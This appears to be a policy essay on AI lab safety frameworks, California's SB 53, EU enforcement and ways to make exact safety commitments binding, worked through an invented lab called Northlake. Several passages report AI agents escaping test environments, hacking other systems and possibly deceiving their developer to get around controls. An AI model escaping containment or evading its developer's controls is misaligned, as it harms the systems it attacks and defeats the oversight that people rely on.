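| What follows from a dangerous result | Named safeguards, with a pause in training in some cases if they are not ready | Risk tiers and an explanation of Anthropic's "approach to mitigations" |
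| Legal force under SB 53 | None as a framework | Anthropic must comply with it |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of danger, but the voluntary policy gave more detail about what Anthropic had to do when it found one. Brittney Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. In her view, Anthropic put its detailed promises where the law could not enforce them and gave the state a vague document that the company could easily follow.

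Anthropic says its compliance framework meets legal requirements, while its voluntary policy sets out what the company believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. This is a reasonable way to protect an ambitious policy, because a careful company might stop publishing experimental ideas if they all became enforceable.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Sixty-seven days later, it dropped its promise to pause. The promise was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, although the company explained its reasons publicly and at length.

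Anthropic could still have dropped the promise if it had used a single document, because it could have amended a legally binding policy on the same day, then published its reasons within 30 days. The main difference would have been that the attorney general could have sued over any breach of the old text between 1 January and 24 February. Even with separate documents, a claim to have followed the voluntary policy could break the law if it was false and Anthropic had no reasonable basis for it, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk.

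### Did other labs do the same?

OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it now names as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". In February, the Midas Project had treated that older framework as legally binding when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

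The two OpenAI documents describe the most dangerous hacking ability in nearly the same words, but set different rules for it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. The legal document has no equivalent rule for its third and highest tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A lawyer could argue that the stricter rule still applies because OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, but no court has ruled on that argument.

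The newer document adds tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks, and OpenAI's failure to publish a tier for Astra gave critics one of their clearest complaints. The document also shows how little a requirement for "measurable" tiers can achieve. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable and says it sets the relevant test scores in advance, but it doesn't publish the scores. Its highest tier refers to flaws in "many" well-protected systems without giving a number.

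For the EU, the same document is only a public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. The Commission may therefore have more precise commitments from OpenAI that outsiders can't see.

xAI seems to have taken a simpler route by rewriting its existing framework in December 2025. The new version borrowed SB 53's wording about models that evade control.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but it judged that these still had "weak teeth". The laws appear to have led labs to describe more without accepting many more firm duties. Two separate compliance documents are good evidence that labs distinguish what they will say from what they will be legally bound by, though the need to satisfy several governments at once would also explain them.

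### Enforcement by early December 2026

California has not announced a penalty or a finding against any company under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, the caption of his complaint cited consumer and nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

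SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover it, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, so lawyers could still argue about whether OpenAI's agents did that. If OpenAI broke a promise in its own framework, the attorney general could sue even if the company had no duty to report the incident.

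Until California brings a case or issues guidance, nobody will know how vague a framework can be and still comply with SB 53, or whether a breach that lasts 100 days counts as one violation or 100. The maximum penalty for such a breach would be $1 million if it is one violation and $100 million if it is 100. The public will also see little of the evidence, because incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised report on incidents.

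Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale and impose fines. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not itself mean that either company had broken the law.

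The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this puts the escaped agents beyond its reach. But the Act requires providers of the most capable models to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it did not cover what happens inside a lab. The Commission will also have to decide how much weight to give a company's own framework. A signatory that ignored its framework would find it harder to show that it complied with the Act, but the breach would not automatically lead to a fine.

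### Do these laws freeze weak promises?

Critics say the laws give official approval to weak voluntary promises. Gallagher argues that even an independent audit would help little, because the auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

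Supporters reply that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), says that acting early could lock in bad rules, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws and says it should not be "the final chapter". According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, so officials could ask for more precision under the existing law. Dean Ball has also defended the decision not to prescribe methods in the law.

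Some of these people have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI, and one of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, joined the California office that receives the labs' reports. All three did the work before they moved, and their new jobs don't make the argument more or less sound.

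The supporters' case is strongest for companies that had been publishing little. Lawfare notes that SB 53 makes the usual practices of the more open labs mandatory for the rest. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report. A company covered by SB 53 that did so today would be breaking the law, and anyone could prove it by comparing the model's release date with the report's publication date. It would be much harder to prove that a framework's "approach" to safeguards was inadequate.

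There is less evidence that disclosure leads to tighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. New York replaced its stricter original text with one close to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These ideas have so far spread between states faster than any state has tightened its own rules, though one year is a short time for a legislature to do so.

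California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by January 2027 and every year after that, but only to the definitions of which models and companies it covers. Stricter frameworks would have to come from something else, such as a new statute or a court ruling on what "compliant" means. New York's financial regulator may be able to act sooner through its own rules.

### Could federal law override the states?

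Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court to block these laws or Congress to pre-empt them.

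On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. Gallagher reports that they would pre-empt state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. By early December, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The labs have taken different positions. In June 2026 Anthropic said Congress should not pre-empt state law unless it enacts a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic itself had proposed. Even then, it wanted pre-emption to cover only the specific tasks Congress had taken over. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's view that California, New York and Illinois are building a common baseline for a national standard. A company that expects a single national rule has a reason to want the states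 to agree on practices it already follows.

Congress could pre-empt SB 53. If it pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, no American law would specifically require Anthropic or OpenAI to follow its compliance framework, and either company could withdraw it. The AI Act would still apply to the models they offer in Europe.

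## What would make exact commitments worth making and keeping?

Current laws can punish a lab for breaking a promise, but they do little to make labs promise anything exact. Labs avoid exact promises because they fear lawsuits and falling behind rivals. When they make promises, they often write the terms themselves, judge their own compliance and change the text when it suits them. Lawmakers and regulators in other fields have tried remedies for most of these problems, with mixed results.

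### Protecting a company that reports its own miss

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain penalties if it meets stated conditions. A legislature could offer one to any lab that publishes an exact safety target, discloses a miss within days and holds back the model until it has fixed the problem.

Suppose Northlake, the invented lab, finds that its filter blocks 984 of the 1,000 agreed requests, six fewer than the 990 it promised. A regulator will fine it $900 million if the miss becomes known, and outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering it if Northlake keeps quiet. Keeping quiet therefore costs Northlake $450 million on average, while disclosing the miss costs the full $900 million. If a safe harbour removed the fine for disclosed misses, disclosure would be cheaper. Northlake would also have less to fear from publishing the 990 target in the first place.

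The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a scheme like this since 1995. A company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though it must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. In a 2011 study, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Some of that improvement may have occurred because companies willing to report themselves were already more inclined to improve.

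A lab could abuse a safe harbour by announcing an impressive target, missing it every time and reporting every miss. The Environmental Protection Agency's safe harbour excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and an AI law would need similar exclusions.

Victims' rights are harder to reconcile with a safe harbour. Dean Ball's 2025 plan for private certifiers would protect participating developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects that kind of exchange. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, though he thinks liability alone can't keep AI safe.

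A narrower safe harbour could cancel the regulator's fine but still allow victims to sue. It would reassure Northlake less, because an injured person's lawyer could show a jury the 990.

### Promises that wait for rivals

Northlake could promise to pause only if its competitors do, as several lab leaders have offered in general terms. An exact version would list the companies and take effect on the day the last of them signed. Northlake would give up nothing by signing early, and once the promise took effect, no signatory could win customers from another that had to pause.

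Treaties often take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 specific countries. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because some of the 44 have not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after countries agreed to it, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

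A promise that takes effect only if every rival joins gives each rival a veto. Labs could instead copy the Montreal Protocol's approach and start once companies with, for example, 80% of the most advanced computing power had signed, but the remaining 20% might belong to the lab that the others fear most.

Each signatory also has to believe that the others are really pausing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that labs log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. They also propose a 15% cap on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a lab starts at 64%. If Northlake had 200,000 chips and started at the same share, it would have to cut the number it uses for this work from 128,000 to 30,000.

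Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay runaway AI progress by a year if it started in January 2027. They concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes that outsiders could easily measure limits on computing power but thinks labs could game them fairly easily. Northlake, for instance, might label an experiment as safety research when its main use is in the next model.

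Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that it is hard to believe any company that promises to pause once things become dangerous, whereas a company that sacrifices something to slow down now shows that it is serious.

A law doesn't have to wait for labs to sign, because it binds every lab in its territory at once. In June 2026, Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The technology site BestHub reported that the rule would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if the developer had AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

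A national law doesn't bind labs in other countries, and Anthropic itself has concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. It also matters who writes the minimum. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leading lab's self-interest doesn't make a rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to choose the numbers.

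### Evaluators inside the company

A lab that judges itself can decide that a borderline model falls short of the trigger, and outsiders rarely see enough to object. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access of its staff. They could see unpublished test runs and would know when the lab's tests first indicated danger. That date would have helped settle the argument over when OpenAI's Astra became "Critical".

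Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on these terms. Parekh explains in *AI* (2026) that the arrangement is based on bank supervision. Large banks have long had government examiners working on site.

Some evidence suggests that close supervision of banks works. In a 2020 study of similar American banks, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that those that received more attention from supervisors made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. But supervisors also need to act on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings about its safety and soundness. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not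 pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

Who chooses and pays the evaluator also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

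A lab that picks its own evaluators could drop one whose findings are inconvenient. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on government support for embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The results from Gujarat suggest funding and independence deserve at least as much attention as access.

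### Tests registered in advance

Even a well-placed evaluator can't do much if a lab is allowed to choose its test after seeing the results. Medicine had the same problem. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, and researchers who had not named their main outcome in advance could emphasize whichever improved.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had its outcomes registered beforehand. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, before publication.

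| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the researchers had been free to choose a main outcome afterwards, the share of successes might have been about the same as in the earlier trials.

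The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, since other things changed over the same decades. Kaplan and Irvin found little sign that tougher comparison treatments explained the fall, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They also considered a shortage of promising new heart drugs as an explanation. In their data, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before the database opened in 2000, so many of those researchers could only have registered after their trials had started.

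The success rate of 8% is also unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review covering many areas of medicine, found that 33 of 120 very large trials (about 28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

For an AI model, a lab would register these details before training ends: the subject of the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the marking scheme and the run that counts. Northlake could then no longer choose among scores of 57%, 59% and 62%. Someone would still have to compare the final report with the register. In late 2015 a team led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes they had registered.

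Registration also can't fix a poor test. If newer models all pass the registered questions easily, Northlake will have an exact result but learn little from it about danger.

### Notice before weakening

A notice period would stop a lab from weakening a rule just as the rule was about to constrain it. The lab would publish the new text and its reasons, then wait perhaps six months before the weaker version took effect. Stricter changes could apply at once. A judge could count a change as a weakening if the new text permits anything the old text forbade. Anthropic's change to its security rules eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 would have counted, because it shortened the list of attackers the company had to stop.

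The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country that wants to leave to give three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it needed to wait only one more day, because the rest of the notice period had already passed in 1993. The notice period allowed time for negotiation, but it couldn't stop a country that was determined to leave.

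A duty to give reasons works best when somebody can reject them. In 1981 the American road safety regulator scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983, because the regulator had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Nobody has comparable power over a lab's reasons, and the laws in California and New York require the lab to give them only after the change.

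The main objection to a long notice period is that a lab could be stuck with a bad rule. If the questions in a safety test leaked, six more months of the same test would protect nobody. An exception could allow a faster change if an outside judge agreed that the old rule no longer worked. A long notice period may also make labs more timid when they first make a promise, much as large fines do.

### What happens when a company sets its own target?

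All of these remedies could leave a lab bound to a target that is far too easy. Sustainability-linked bonds have tested that possibility. A company that issues one borrows money and promises to meet an environmental or social target, and it usually pays investors a higher interest rate if it fails.

*Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) gives the example of a bond from the food company General Mills, which borrowed $500 million in 2021 at 2.25% a year. If the company failed to cut certain greenhouse gas emissions by 21% between 2020 and 2025, the rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, adding $1.25 million a year in interest. A similar loan brought the possible penalty to $2.25 million, or 0.52% of the interest General Mills paid in 2021.

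Feldhütter and colleagues used companies' past results to calculate the chance that each would miss its target. The average chance was between 14% and 39%, depending on the assumptions. A company whose target continued its past trend would miss it about half the time, so even 39% suggests that companies chose targets somewhat easier than continuing their past trends.

GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* takes the opposite view, because some of the first companies to face their deadlines missed their targets. The Greek utility Public Power Corp did, and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen had to pay a higher rate. The Italian energy company Enel also missed an emissions target and had to pay an extra €25 million, or 0.44% of its interest bill. These cases show that the targets were not empty, but not that they were hard, since a 14% to 39% chance of missing would produce a few failures.

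Companies can weaken a penalty without changing the target. IFC's *Making sustainability-linked bonds more impactful* describes how a deadline late in the bond's term leaves few interest payments to increase, and how a right to repay the bond early lets a company escape the penalty. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a World Bank paper, found that bonds with larger penalties were more likely to have late deadlines. OpenAI's four-year pledge of computing power also had a late deadline.

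Researchers disagree on whether investors are overpaying. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability*, found that some companies got a "free lunch" because they saved more on interest than they could ever lose in penalties. Feldhütter and colleagues, using a different method, found that the average saving was smaller than the total penalty. Either way, companies set their own targets, so a higher penalty gives them a reason to set easier ones.

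### Who else could write the standard?

American companies can't choose their own definition of profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission has legal power over listed companies' accounting, but since 1973 it has left most of the rule-writing to a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Its members must cut ties with their former employers. Since 2002, compulsory fees on listed companies have funded the board, so no company can punish it by withholding money. A similar body for AI could set the biology test and its pass mark, and a regulator could make them binding.

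Independence did not protect the accounting board from politics. In the early 1990s it proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, and in 1994 the Senate passed a resolution opposing it by 88 votes to 9. The board backed down and asked companies mainly to disclose the expense. It did not require them to deduct it from profits until 2004, after the Enron scandal.

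The board also learned that companies will arrange deals to fall just below an exact threshold. Under a rule from 1976, a company had to treat a lease as a purchase, and show the debt in its accounts, if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies arranged leases worth 89%. In 2016 the board abandoned that approach and required companies to record nearly all leases longer than a year. An AI standards body should expect labs to build models that score just below its threshold, and it would need the power to change that threshold.

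Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have competing private regulators write more of the rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators set the technical requirements, and any that fails to achieve the government's outcomes can lose its licence. Specialists could then keep the tests up to date without waiting for a slow legislature to act.

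A lab could shop around for the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should pay private regulators. Paying them only when they catch unsafe conduct works badly, because labs learn how hard the regulators are looking. The paper recommends paying them routinely and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

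Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough expertise to judge results, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic. Results are difficult to judge when the aim is to prevent catastrophes. A government can count how many people a bank refuses credit, but it can't wait for a pandemic to learn that a private regulator was too lax. The required outcomes would have to be things that happen often enough to count, such as harmful requests that get past a filter.

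### The case for goals that bind nobody

Anthropic has chosen another way to avoid easy targets. It publishes ambitious goals without promising to meet them, then grades itself in public. It has met most of its roadmap goals so far. One remaining goal is to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic will explain why if it decides not to publish the framework.

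The evidence from bonds supports this approach. If a penalty leads companies to choose easy targets, removing it may lead them to choose harder ones. A goal can also cover research that might fail, which a company could not sensibly guarantee. Staff still have a date to work towards, and Holden Karnofsky credits that kind of pressure with much of what Anthropic's earlier policy achieved.

British listed companies have had a similar system since the 1990s. They must follow a code on how to run their boards or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied it in 2010 and found that compliance had risen over time, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that contained little information. Investors did not seem to demand better ones.

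Nonbinding goals are weakest when they become hard to keep, because explaining a missed goal is always easier than accepting a three-month delay. They suit work whose outcome nobody can predict, such as inventing a better way to detect deception in models. A lab has less excuse for offering only a goal when it already knows how to do the work, such as keeping a filter running or publishing a report on release day.

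### What do Amodei and OpenAI propose?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the first four at length:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
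- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing:** an agency could stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei wants federal law to set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable, although safety work may continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for the law. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments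 rather than permanent commitments.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also published the proposals by Westover and by Larsen and Dean. He supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. The group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days would do so by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout. Both estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland thinks disputes over which models the government should block are unavoidable at present, but he prefers such disputes to leaving the decision with the companies.

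The sharpest disagreement concerns the fifth principle. Johnson reports that Amodei considered a cap on computing power for research but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because companies would then gain from making their models safer. Westover replies that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects that commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve weak arguments. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

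Westover's alternatives are easier to check. One is a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research, though a model's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Amodei's test is more directly related to the danger, but somebody has to judge whether a company has passed it.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, becomes relative to people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also says that it suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents escaped, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits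 on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and a better model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of five. OpenAI could turn this into an exact limit by naming a body of text and the lowest permitted perplexity on it, though good prediction is only an indirect sign of danger.

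OpenAI has not done so. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI accepts that limits should exist, but it has not yet specified one that a lab could break.

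| Proposal | What would trigger the duty? | Is the trigger exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments | Starting to train or internally use a new frontier model | Yes, if the law defines "frontier" |
| Amodei: power to block | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | No |
| Amodei: waiting period | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | No, although the 60 to 90 days are |
| Amodei: pacing | Capability without matching safety | Not until an agency sets thresholds |
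| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Training a model that advances the frontier | No, although the 14 days are |
| OpenAI: capability limits | Successive thresholds, perhaps in perplexity | No, because it gives no number |
| Westover: six-month lag | The model's age | Yes, if the law defines when a model is finished |
| Larsen and Dean: computing cap | More than 15% of computing power on capability research | Yes, but sorting the work takes judgement |

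### A complete commitment, put to the test

Northlake could combine several of these remedies in one promise. Birch and Cedar are invented rivals, and the Alder Institute is an invented tester paid from a common fund.

> Once Birch and Cedar sign the same promise, it binds Northlake and every company Northlake controls. Before outsiders can use a new model, the Alder Institute will test it once on 1,600 unseen questions, using the biology test Alder registered before training began. If the model scores 47% or more, Northlake must hold it back until Alder confirms that a filter blocks at least 990 of 1,000 unseen harmful requests. Alder will publish every result within five days, and its rulings are final. If Alder finds that Birch or Cedar has broken the promise, Northlake may leave after 90 days' public notice. Any other weakening of the promise takes effect six months after Northlake publishes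 its reasons, and never applies to a model already in training.

Alder's experts believe that the danger begins at 50%, and they set the trigger at 47% to allow for chance. Northlake's new model gets 755 questions right, or 47.2%. Four fewer right answers would have put it below the trigger, so Northlake's managers ask for a second run. The promise allows only one, and Alder registered the marking scheme in advance, so the managers can't dispute how half-right answers were marked either.

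Northlake may be holding back a harmless model. If the questions are independent, a model that would get 46% right in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the trigger. In exchange, a model at the real danger line of 50% has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of scoring below the trigger.

**A rival's release.** Northlake's filter needs three more months. A week into the wait, Cedar releases a model without asking Alder to test it. Alder rules that Cedar has broken the promise, and Northlake gives 90 days' notice that it will leave. The filter is ready by the time the notice period ends, so Northlake gains almost nothing on this model by leaving. It loses some customers to Cedar while it waits, but it knew when it signed the longest it could have to wait after a rival cheated.

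If the release comes from Dogwood, a lab that never signed, Northlake is still bound by its commitment. Northlake should therefore have insisted that Dogwood sign too if Dogwood was strong enough to take most of Northlake's customers. If Dogwood refused, only a law could bind Dogwood.

**A wish to amend.** On 1 March Northlake announces that it wants to raise the trigger to 55%, because new research suggests that models scoring 50% can't really help a beginner. The change takes effect on 1 September, so it won't apply to the model that Alder has just tested. If the research is right, the filter will block harmless questions from biologists for some months.

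The announcement also exposes a gap in the wording. Northlake starts training another model in June, after it has published the change but before the change takes effect. The promise doesn't specify which of those dates decides whether a model is "already in training", so Alder would have to rule on that. Northlake could have avoided the question by adding "when the change takes effect" to the end of the promise.
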